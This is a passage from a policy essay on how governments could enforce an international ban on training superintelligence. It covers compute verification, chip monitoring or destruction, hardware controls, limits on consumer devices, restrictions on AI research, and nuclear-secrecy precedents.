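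Engineers began testing such systems in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running another test on H100 servers, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the system. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that governments could add to existing chips using mostly off-the-shelf parts. It depends on guards and inspectors to make sure nobody rewires the equipment. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data center, which would test these methods at a more realistic scale than a few racks.

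Checking inference is harder because a company may legally run an old model but not use it for forbidden AI research, and the two uses can look the same from outside. Inspectors might have to read users' prompts to tell them apart. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticizing Plan A, warns that such access would let governments watch nearly everything people do with AI. The design in the working paper is meant to prevent this by keeping confidential data inside the building and releasing only information that both sides have agreed to share. That protects users from foreign inspectors, but it is less clear what would stop their own government from demanding more.

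### Monitoring, disabling or destroying

The main danger of leaving chips in use is a short breakout time, the time an actor would need to build superintelligence after deciding to break the ban. A country that expelled the inspectors from a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 FLOP in about eight months. With a million, it would need 23 days. Finding the right methods could take much longer than the training, but a government might have done that research in secret first.

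| Choice | Existing AI services | Breakout time | Can governments undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored use | Continue | Weeks or months for the training run | Yes |
| Disabling | Stop on the disabled chips | Slightly longer, because the chips need restarting | Yes |
| Destruction | Stop on the destroyed chips | A decade or more if chip production also ends | No |

Scher and colleagues prefer to let existing chips run under monitoring. They expect inspectors to notice a violation and other countries to act on it in time. Putting the chips in known places also makes it easier to cut their power or bomb them. They also argue that letting members keep their chips gives countries a reason to join. Where inspectors can't verify what chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off and prove that they stay off.

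Disabling chips is most useful as a temporary measure while verification technology improves. It gives up the benefits of the chips, but a government that later changes its mind could still restart them. Governments could make a restart slower and more noticeable by storing the chips far from the cooling and networking equipment they need.

Destruction gives other countries the most time to respond to a violation, but only if governments also stop new production, since the violator could otherwise buy replacements. Destroying chips would also affect far more than chatbots. The five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch thinks much of the rest went to uses like recommendation systems, image generation and biology. Any chips that escaped destruction would become more valuable. A country that hid 100,000 H100s would gain little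 military advantage if its rivals still had millions under monitoring, but it might gain a large one if they had none.

The best choice may change over time, because better algorithms shorten the breakout time. If algorithms improve 1.5× a year, the eight-month breakout time of a 100,000-chip data center would shrink to about four days after ten years. No international body could reliably detect a violation, agree on a response and carry it out that quickly. Governments that start by allowing monitored use should therefore plan to reduce the number of chips later, unless they can almost stop algorithmic progress. They could do some of this cheaply by not replacing chips that wear out.

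### Compensation and proof of destruction

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Replacing the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 with H100s, at their 2025 price of about $31,000 each, would cost about $625 billion. Compensation for the chips would be lower because newer chips cost less per operation, but owners would also want money for buildings and power equipment that no longer had a use.

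Monitoring chips costs much less than destroying them, because owners can keep using them. Scher and colleagues suggest offering subsidized electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored sites, or buying the chips outright. They also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, since someone might repair them and use them secretly.

An owner could easily hide a chip by claiming to have destroyed it, so the draft treats every broken or surplus chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips unsupervised or sell the parts without permission. Inspectors would watch the chips being destroyed by an approved method and file a certificate, which they could match against the serial numbers in the register.

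### Controls built into the chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a chip feature that reports or restricts how or where the owner uses the chip. Such features could eventually let governments supervise chips without gathering them into known buildings.

Location reporting is the simplest way to monitor existing chips. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometers from the server. This can show that a chip is still in roughly the right region. It can't find a chip whose owner has disconnected it from the network, although inspectors would know from the missing replies that something was wrong.

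Time-limited licenses deal with disconnected chips. A chip works at full speed only while its license is valid, and the authority renews the license only if the chip is where it should be. A stolen chip then stops working even if nobody finds it. The license period has to be short compared with a forbidden training run. With 90-day licenses, 30,000 stolen H100s could perform about 10^26 FLOP before they stopped. The 660,000 chips smuggled into China could perform 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in the same period, so licenses would have to last less than five weeks to guard against a theft that large.

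Remote shutdown lets an authority switch off a chip at any time by sending it a command. Under Plan A, chips in data centers would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either the United States or China halt them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that this technology might not be ready in time, in which case the two countries would use cruder kill switches. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a country less dependent on AI could shut down everyone's chips to gain an advantage, and that neither government would want its rival to have that power. The two governments might also never agree on whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

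| Mechanism | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Possible on some existing chips through a software update | Owners can refuse the update, and states could probably defeat it |
| Time-limited licenses | Not ready for use against states | Existing chips work without a license |
| Remote shutdown | Crude switches possible, secure versions unfinished | A rival or a hacker could misuse it |

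Scher and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate that mechanisms able to resist capable governments would take two to five years to develop, and that less secure versions would be available in months. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then. Installing the finished mechanisms on existing chips could take another one or two years, and governments would already need to know where the chips were. The mechanisms can therefore make a census easier to maintain, but they can't replace the initial search.

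### Current law

No country has anything close to the register that the MIRI draft requires, but American export rules contain parts of one. In January 2026, the Trump administration imposed new conditions on chipmakers as part of a policy of selling some AI chips to China. According to Astral Codex Ten, chipmakers must verify their customers' identities and show that those customers verify their own customers' identities. They must also certify the physical security of the sites that receive the chips and have an outside laboratory confirm that the chips are no faster than reported.

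These are conditions on sales, so they don't cover chips that buyers already have. Export controls also generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without some kind of customer check, the American government can't know how China uses its computing power. The January rules provide some of that information, but only for the chips they cover.

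The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The Remote Access Security Act deals with renting chips through the cloud. Both bills were still awaiting passage in 2026. Even if they became law, they would mainly help the United States track chips abroad. Neither is meant to let China verify American chips, which a treaty would also have to do.

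### Plan A's 99% target

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* relies on a fuller system in which chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, and nobody could resell a chip without permission. Astral Codex Ten compares this to US regulation of addictive medicines and guesses that it would raise chip prices by a few percent. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide and customer records would help trace the others. It thinks a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That is much longer than the two years in the table above, presumably because a secret project also has to do the research.

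Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any of this could happen on schedule. Plan A calls for declarations and monitoring equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years. Friedman points out that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist. Work on physical inspection, reliable reporting, large-scale monitoring and preventing monitored chips from leaking secrets either hasn't started or is behind schedule. Astral Codex Ten is more hopeful, suggesting that the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years.

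Even if the technology were ready, governments would need the legal power to install it. Friedman notes that American data centers are private property, that Congress and the courts would have a say, and that a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. China would have to open military-linked sites to foreigners, which its government is poorly suited to do. Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries in the supply chain would want something in return for taking part.

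Three years is a reasonable target for finding most of the chips, because five companies own 71% of them and have little chance of hiding a large data center. That looks too short to verify what 99% of the chips are doing, because the 2026 pilots covered only a few racks.

The last 1% or 2% would also be hard to find. Smuggled chips alone made up about 3% of the world's stock in 2025, twice the 1.5% that Plan A expects to lose. Even if the stock only doubles every year, it will reach 160 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, just before the deal in Plan A. The missing 1.5% would then be 2.4 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

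## Extending enforcement to personal computers and phones

Even a perfect register of AI chips would leave out personal computers and phones. Neither the MIRI draft nor Plan A would restrict ordinary laptops and phones at the start, and governments have no reason to until people can use them for something dangerous. People could run a dangerous model that somebody else had trained, train one on a single machine, or pool millions of devices to train one. These three uses would become possible at very different times.

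### Running a dangerous model at home

Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so this danger comes earliest. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models anywhere.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests | 6.3 months |
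| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 12.4 months |

A card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, has 32 gigabytes. Epoch assumed users compress each parameter to about half a byte and keep nearly 9 gigabytes free for the text the model is working on and other overhead. That leaves room for about 40 billion parameters, so Covenant-72B would be too big. Epoch then drew one trend line through the scores of the best models that fit and another through the scores of the best models overall, and measured the gap between the lines in months.

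The true lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Epoch also assumed that the card would hold only about 8,000 tokens of text at a time, while some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens per answer. Storing 20,000 tokens would leave room on the card for only about 25 billion parameters. Users can fit larger models onto a card if they accept slower or worse answers, but Epoch thinks this would shorten the lag only modestly.

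Epoch AI's latest update, from May 2026, compares open-weight models of any size with the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters secret. Epoch AI found that the open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Many of these open models are much too large for a gaming card, so models that run on home computers are presumably more than four months behind. AI Engineer (2026) reports a prediction by Ahmad Osman, a startup founder, that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of 2026, in late 2027. He calls that estimate conservative. If he is right, home models could be well over a year behind the best closed models.

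The lag is roughly how long governments would have after the first dangerous model appears before people can run an equally capable one at home, if other developers carry on as before. Once people have downloaded such a model, nobody can recall the copies. Governments would then have to control inference, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures than controlling training.

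A training ban would remove much of what keeps the lag short. Epoch attributes the short lag to larger training runs for open models, distillation from stronger models and better gaming cards. Under a ban, only the cards would keep improving freely. Plan A would forbid companies to train new open-weight models after 2030, but Astral Codex Ten explains that nobody would search home computers for older models.

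The old models could be quite capable. In July 2026 Alexander expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and the US government had already temporarily banned Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism. Governments may want to control such models for those reasons, but a ban on superintelligence doesn't need to cover them as long as they don't help much in building superintelligence.

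### Training on one machine or on millions

Training a superintelligence on one home computer is much further off. A new gaming card couldn't do it until about year 11 if algorithms improve 3× a year, or year 26 if they improve 1.5× a year. But a falling cluster limit would cover such cards years earlier.

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on pooled phones and computers would take 5 to 10% of all those in the world today, according to Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten. The share is so large because small devices have little memory and slow connections, which make them far less useful than their speed suggests. Alexander can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many devices, and thinks it would be impossible to do so secretly.

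Plan A still treats growth in the number of devices as a risk. If AI made the economy grow explosively, factories might produce so many phones and computers that one actor could gather the equivalent of 5 to 10% of today's unnoticed. Governments would therefore step in if production was on course to about double. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s.

Algorithms matter more than factory output, and this trigger does not account for them. At 3× a year, algorithmic progress does as much in under eight months as doubling the number of devices in the world. The share of the world's devices needed to train a model like today's would fall from 10% to 0.1% in a little over four years, or in about eleven years at 1.5×. It would be safer to recalculate each year what share a dangerous training run would need, and to act when that share is small enough that someone could gather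 the devices secretly.

A government could also buy gaming cards in bulk and put them in a data center. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written before GPT-5, examined whether China might do this to get around American restrictions. It estimated that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips, which IAPS expected to be only about three times as fast at training large models in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035.

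A million fast gaming cards running at half speed would perform 10^27 FLOP in about four months, if they could all work on one model. This is probably the most serious threat from consumer hardware in the first decade of a ban, and it doesn't involve computers in people's homes.

### Controls on home devices

The table lists six possible controls, from the least to the most intrusive.

| Control | What the authorities learn about the user | Who is affected |
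|---|---|---|
| Tax or cap on consumer chips | Nothing | Everyone who buys a device, through its price |
| Chips that train AI poorly | Nothing | Buyers of new devices, mainly those who use AI at home |
| Purchase registration | Who they are and what they bought | Anyone who buys more than a set amount |
| Signed code | Which programs people submit for approval | Owners of costly accelerators and people who write software for them |
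| Workload reports | At least how hard the chip is working, at most the data itself | Every owner of a covered device, perhaps billions |
| Home inspections | Everything in the house | Suspects, their families and victims of false alarms |

A tax makes home computing more expensive, so people buy less of it. Under cap-and-trade, a government limits how much computing capacity manufacturers may sell to consumers each year and lets them trade permits. Plan A would use measures like these to keep the number of devices too small for anyone to pool in secret. These measures don't stop a buyer with plenty of money or remove devices people already own. A tax that doubled the price of gaming cards would offset nine years of hardware improvement at the recent rate of 8% a year, but not improvements in algorithms.

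Redesigned chips would run games and ordinary software but train AI slowly. Manufacturers could slow the low-precision matrix units, reduce the memory or slow the links between cards. The chip doesn't have to report anything, so its owner loses no privacy. Under Plan A, manufacturers could sell as many redesigned chips as they liked, and only chips of the old design would count towards the cap.

Nvidia has tried something similar. In 2021 it began selling gaming cards that detected a popular kind of cryptocurrency mining and ran it at about half speed, because miners were buying up the cards that gamers wanted. Miners eventually got around the limit. IAPS reports that Nvidia has also limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. Such limits push companies to buy expensive data-center chips instead, so manufacturers might resist this control less than the others.

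A chip that trains AI poorly is hard to define in law, because designers would aim for the best performance the definition allowed. IAPS knew of no technical definition that designers couldn't game. It advised American officials to keep their existing test for now, which is based on whether the maker designed or marketed a chip for data centers. Even a successful redesign would only gain time. If it made training ten times slower, better algorithms would make up the difference in about two years if their efficiency grew 3× a year, or just under six years at 1.5×.

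Purchase registration would work like the American rules for some addictive medicines, under which pharmacies enter each sale in a database. Officials would learn who owned a powerful graphics card but not how it was used. People could avoid a register of single cards by buying second-hand or getting a friend to buy for them. Registering only bulk orders makes more sense, because a secret project needs many more cards than a household. MIRI's starting cluster limit is equivalent to 79 fast gaming cards, so a threshold of ten cards would be well below the limit and still exempt nearly all gamers.

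Some of the groundwork for extending enforcement to consumer devices exists. CNAS (2024) notes that the United States began requiring permission to export certain consumer graphics chips in October 2023. IAPS points out that a handful of American companies dominate the market, so stronger checks on their part could help expose smuggling.

A device that requires signed code runs only programs that carry a cryptographic signature from an approved authority. iPhones and game consoles largely work this way. Apple, for example, reviews apps before offering them in its store. In the LessWrong discussion about training superintelligence on a laptop, Habryka proposed the same rule for AI chips that cost more than $1,000, and thought it would hardly change anyone's life. The authority would learn which programs people wanted to run, though not necessarily who ran them.

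At that price the rule could also cover the RTX 5090. Gamers would notice little, because studios could get their games signed, but researchers and amateur programmers write new code every day and might need approval for each version. The authority could avoid this by signing general-purpose tools that run any code the user writes, but people could then use those tools to train AI models.

Locked phones and consoles are a weaker precedent than they seem. No law requires the locks, and anyone who wants an open machine can buy a PC. People have also broken the locks on phones and consoles. This does limited harm to a console maker, which only needs most of its customers to keep paying for games. A breakable lock on AI chips would likewise be enough to stop people from pooling devices, since a project that needs a twentieth of the world's devices can't expect all their owners to break the locks.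 It would be inadequate once a single unlocked machine could train a superintelligence.

An authority would learn from workload reports what kind of computation a device had done. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes reports that could verify the amount of compute, the data and the training methods a developer used, while protecting privacy. Ammann and Dalrymple likewise argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that hardware could verify claims about AI development without exposing sensitive information. Both works are mainly about AI developers and data centers.

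Monitoring on home computers could collect little data. A graphics card might count the operations that look like training and send a single number if the total passed a threshold. Its owner would have to trust that it sent nothing else, and a government could use a later software update to collect more. A computer kept offline would send nothing. If a billion devices reported and one in 100,000 raised a false alarm each year, investigators would also have 10,000 innocent owners to look into.

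People who use AI over the internet already give up some of this privacy. According to Astral Codex Ten, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities about a user before the company banned the account, and the user later killed eight people in Canada. People can avoid that kind of scrutiny by running a model at home, but workload reports could remove that option.

As a last resort, police would search homes for machines doing forbidden training, probably after a tip or a suspicious purchase. They would see everything else in the house too, and might still miss the training, because a gaming PC that trains AI looks like any other and uses no more electricity than a kitchen appliance. American police generally need a warrant based on probable cause, and owning an ordinary computer wouldn't provide that.

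Taxes, redesigned chips and registration of bulk orders make it harder to gather many devices, and they help even if some people evade them. But they can't reliably stop one person with one machine. If a home computer could ever train a superintelligence, governments would have to rely on locks, reports and searches that nobody could evade.

### Would a long ban need a police state?

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Matthew Barnett, 2023; not the Barnett who studied pretraining innovations at MIRI) argues that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state. Using Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, Barnett expects people will eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international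 ban raised hardware prices by 1,000%, he thinks a decade of progress might cancel out the increase.

He also thinks most algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and ideas that people share online. To stop it, governments would have to police what people ordinarily consider free speech. A country that broke the ban could also become enormously rich. He doubts that governments could enforce a long ban without something like a world government, since they haven't eliminated tax havens, where the reward for breaking the rules is much smaller.

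To illustrate this, he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay on the "vulnerable world" hypothesis. Bostrom asks what would happen if some invention let almost anyone cause a catastrophe cheaply. Among billions of people, somebody would probably do it, and punishing them afterwards would be too late, so governments would have to catch people in the act. In Bostrom's vignette, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck and may not take it off. Its cameras and microphones upload everything for computers to interpret, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit.

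This argument applies to a ban only if ordinary people can build superintelligence with hardware they have at home. If building it takes a warehouse of gaming cards or a twentieth of the world's devices, governments can monitor chips instead of people. Gaming cards would take 17 to 25 years to become fast enough for even a 10^24 FLOP run at Matthew Barnett's historical rate of hardware improvement, and about 75 years at their own recent rate.

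Heninger replies that governments have held back whole technologies without a police state. American regulators made nuclear power plants so expensive that hardly anyone built new ones for about 45 years, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Only one researcher is known to have edited the genes of human babies, and China arrested him. Heninger expects a long ban on AI to drive money and talent into other industries, which would greatly slow algorithmic progress. He argues that when regulation destroys a center of innovation, it usually doesn't reappear in another country.

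Most of Heninger's examples are easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence would be. Nobody can build a nuclear power plant at home, and one illegal plant wouldn't endanger the world. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing treaties against them, and an AI ban couldn't survive that kind of cheating. Most of his evidence also covers only about fifty years. A gaming card would remain unable to train a superintelligence for that long only if combined progress in chips and algorithms stayed below about 29% a year, assuming that the training takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods.

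Heninger's argument therefore depends on research slowing sharply once the money has gone, while Matthew Barnett's depends on small groups continuing to make progress without it. MIRI's study of pretraining innovations gives some support to the second assumption, since many of the innovations needed little hardware. The two men's views are closer than the phrase "police state" suggests. Matthew Barnett cites American nuclear power as a model for how a long de facto ban could come about. He also says that his conclusion depends on how well humanity can coordinate, and that he would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe.

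In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends Plan A's rules for AI chips by comparing them to the controls on addictive medicines. The controls on Xanax cause a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, yet a month's supply still costs about $14. Alexander contrasts this with the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. The Xanax comparison works for AI chips because a few factories make them and a few large companies buy most of them. If dangerous hardware were in hundreds of millions of homes, enforcement would look more like the campaign against cocaine. Alexander's argument therefore holds only if home hardware stays well behind data centers.

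Some commenters on his post feared the later stage. One, who had built a home computer from old server parts, pointed out that high-end chips get cheaper until hobbyists can afford them, so rules written for data centers could eventually cover a home workstation. This commenter especially feared chips that control what their owners may do, and would accept only rules for hardware too powerful to run from an ordinary 120-volt outlet. Such an outlet can power about two H100s. If algorithms improved 3× a year and governments lowered MIRI's cluster limit to match, the limit would fall below two H100s after about two years.

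Another commenter replied that only a tiny fraction of people would lose something they cared about, and that anyone who believes superintelligence endangers humanity should think about more than a hobby. That is a good answer for a redesigned chip, which takes away one use of a computer and reports nothing, but a weaker one for signed code, because whoever controls the signatures could later forbid programs unrelated to AI. The commenters' objection is strongest if governments tend to expand such powers.

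Scher and colleagues also consider it morally undesirable to monitor home computers. They would instead restrict AI research so that home computers never become dangerous. That restriction would have to last as long as the ban, because if it failed, the only control left would be the monitoring they reject.

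## Restricting research on more efficient AI

Governments may need to restrict research long before home computers become dangerous. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Barnett (2026) expects some restrictions to be necessary if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months. In earlier work cataloguing 36 pretraining innovations, he suggested combining compute caps with other tools, such as laws.

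*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that even the strictest hardware controls wouldn't stop language models from improving, because some advances don't depend on compute. Few governments monitor research on algorithms, partly because they worry about harming innovation. But slowing algorithmic progress from 3× to 1.5× a year would make any training limit last almost three times as long.

### What the MIRI draft prohibits

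Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop capabilities from rising once compute is fixed. Article VIII of their draft treaty restricts four kinds of work: better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. The treaty's technical body would label each restricted activity Controlled or Banned. Researchers could do Controlled work if they let the body review it. Nobody could do Banned work, or fund, host, teach or publish it. The ban covers many kinds of help so that a company can't evade it by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

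Research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for particular tasks, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. That test is easy to apply to a model that reads X-rays, but much harder to apply to a new training method developed for one narrow purpose. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, so an official in 2017 could reasonably have classed their work as research on a specific application.

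In training runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on the approved list, so inspectors don't have to judge whether an unfamiliar method is dangerous. The list covers model designs, training algorithms, ways of choosing or generating data, and ways of dividing work among chips. An unfamiliar method would also be evidence that somebody had done restricted research, but nobody checks the code for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

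The list leaves out prompting and other methods that don't change a model's parameters. The commentary on Article VIII says the ban must cover better inference too, but the article names only training methods. Since reasoning models have gained so much from longer inference, negotiators should add inference methods to the article.

### Interviews, job records and whistleblowers

Under Article IX, each government would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers in neighboring fields, punish violations, and give people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations such as former AI labs.

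Governments could also pay researchers to work on something else. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did this for former Soviet nuclear scientists. Paying 5,000 AI researchers a million dollars each would cost $5 billion a year, less than a tenth of what companies spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025.

Article X protects whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, cancels any contract that would silence them, and requires governments to offer them asylum. Their evidence can lead to a challenge inspection, for which a country must open the suspected site within 24 hours. However, both the United States and China must consent to the inspection, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratory and leave the other to rely on its spies.

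Barnett adds that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers would probably keep them out of classified research programs too. Its rivals would then suspect a secret AI project whether or not one existed.

### How many people could do the work?

Scher and colleagues think verification is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They counted 2,708 people on six lists of contributors that companies published for their models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3. They then raised the estimate to about 5,000 to account for companies that publish no list. The head of an Amazon AI lab said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget.

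The last column of the table assumes that a team of interviewers sees two people a day, 200 days a year.

| Group | Rough size | Teams needed to interview everyone yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | 13 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 175 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 2,500 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million or so | 25,000 |

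Interviewing the first two groups would be cheap compared with the rest of the treaty. But the smallest estimates include only people who build leading models with thousands of chips. A ban also has to account for anyone who could find a better method on a small cluster, and nobody has counted them.

AI systems make the headcount even less informative. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) reports results from PostTrainBench, a test that gives an AI system ten hours on one GPU to improve an open-weight model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, and the best system scored 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% in August. With more than 4,000 hours of H100 time, the August system reached 51.6%, slightly above the human score of 51.1%. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 7 × 10^21 FLOP in 4,000 hours. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could do that in under two weeks and stay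 below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

PostTrainBench mostly measures skillful use of known methods, so a high score shows that a few people can now direct work that used to take a team, but not that an AI could invent an architecture as important as the transformer. Barnett points out that a government would struggle to secretly recruit many top researchers. Recruiting five and giving them thousands of AI assistants would be much easier to hide. He expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate the research. The estimate of thousands or tens of thousands of people may still be right, but that number no longer limits how much research a secret project can do. Inspectors would also have to control the chips that run the assistants.

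### Prohibition, secrecy or publication

A ban on this research is meant to work by taking away its funding, jobs and respectability. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law and look for other careers. The main objection is that governments can't verify that small projects comply. Scher and colleagues concede that work on an alternative kind of AI might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware.

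A milder policy would restrict only publication and investment. Ideas would spread more slowly, so each group would have to rediscover what others already knew, and few could afford to test their ideas at scale. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, built their businesses on the transformer, which Google had published. In the LessWrong discussion about training superintelligence on a laptop, Habryka was about 85% confident that stopping industrial-scale investment would be enough. He would leave most computer science alone but have the authorities visit anyone who tried to publish a way to double training efficiency.

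If every discovery were shared with American and Chinese officials but kept from the public, either government could use a very efficient algorithm in a hidden project. Other countries might also respond to the secrecy by spending more on their own research.

Plan A takes the opposite approach and makes nearly all AI research public immediately. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo calls this the plan's second principle, after buying time. A company gains little advantage from a discovery it has to share right away, so it has less reason to pay for the research. Outside experts could also spot a dangerous line of work early and press governments to ban it. Regulators would steer companies toward improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge training datasets.

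Critics object that nobody can take back a published discovery. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, 47% if auditors filtered what left the research sites, and 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed data centers. It accepts the higher figure because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Critics also argue that companies would still want to be first, and that people could use published methods to improve open-weight models they already have.

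Openness about who is still racing can backfire too. *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper by MIT and Columbia researchers that Clark describes, models two companies developing a dangerous technology. If each can quickly see whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to let the other stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore make an agreement to stop early collapse, until detection becomes fast enough to restore it. The model covers companies watching each other's progress, not publishing algorithms, so its warning applies only partly to Plan A.

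Full publication makes more sense for Plan A's ten-year slowdown, in which companies keep developing AI under supervision, than for a halt lasting decades. Cutting off investment would probably help a long ban most, because payrolls and large purchases are easier to monitor than ideas. The ban would still need to keep a few especially dangerous results unpublished.

### Could a cheap kind of AI come from small experiments?

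In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that cutting off investment won't be enough. He thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for superintelligence, and that somebody will eventually find one that works more like the brain. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a mostly uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it allowed people to invent farming, science and computers. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

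Byrnes guesses that a human-level, brain-like AI could be trained from scratch on about one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Once the approach starts to look impressive, he expects superintelligence to take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which helps little beyond what humans already know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, and the same process that got it to human level would probably take it further.

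In Byrnes's view, the important work is being done now by researchers who experiment with toy models and post their results online, and once they succeed, tens of thousands of people around the world could train a superintelligence. A year-long run on one gaming card would stay below every compute threshold in the MIRI draft. Article VIII of the draft would forbid the research, and the technical body could extend the ban to brain-inspired AI. But Byrnes thinks regulation of toy models is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He also warns that many people looking for alternatives to language models sincerely describe their work as making AI more controllable or interpretable, so officials might exempt the research he considers most dangerous.

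The opposing view is that new ideas become powerful only when companies spend a lot on them. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says deep learning has begun to look like "the final AI paradigm", with intelligence mostly a matter of enough compute. Even the search for alternatives is partly industrial. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes large investments in other approaches.

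In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander notes that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. He expects the next such invention to spread faster because the chips already exist. A ban would deny developers the use of those chips, so it should work well only against inventions that need scaling.

Alexander also uses a rule of thumb to estimate when the next advance as big as the transformer will come. Nine years have passed since the last one, so he gives a 25% chance of another within three years. The same rule gives about 70% within twenty years. The rule assumes research goes on as usual, but a ban meant to last decades should be designed to survive at least one such advance.

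Several kinds of evidence could help decide between Byrnes's and Habryka's views. If Byrnes is right, some small experimental system should eventually learn with far less data and compute than a transformer of the same size, and show this advantage without a huge training run. A theory of the cortex should also lead to simulations that can do what the cortex does. Byrnes admits that today's simulations are unimpressive toys. If progress on alternatives nearly stopped when investors left, that would favor Habryka.

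The future of language models is a less decisive test, because even if they become superintelligent, an algorithm that needs less compute could still exist, and they might find it. Byrnes predicts that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He also expected them to remain ordinary research tools, which looks doubtful after their mathematical discoveries in 2026.

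### What nuclear secrecy let through

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for restricting dangerous research, and laser enrichment shows how far governments have taken those restrictions. Reactors and bombs need uranium enriched in the isotope U-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. The chemist Richard Zare explained in an openly published article that each isotope absorbs slightly different colors of light, so a precisely tuned laser can pick one out. Cheap, compact equipment for doing this would make secret bomb programs easier.

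Governments kept some results secret, but not for long. According to *Laser Isotope Enrichment*, Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, first enriched uranium with lasers in 1976 and kept the details classified until 1978. *Separating Isotopes With Lasers*, later published in the laboratory's magazine, *Los Alamos Science*, said the field was generously funded mainly in the hope of producing cheap enriched uranium.

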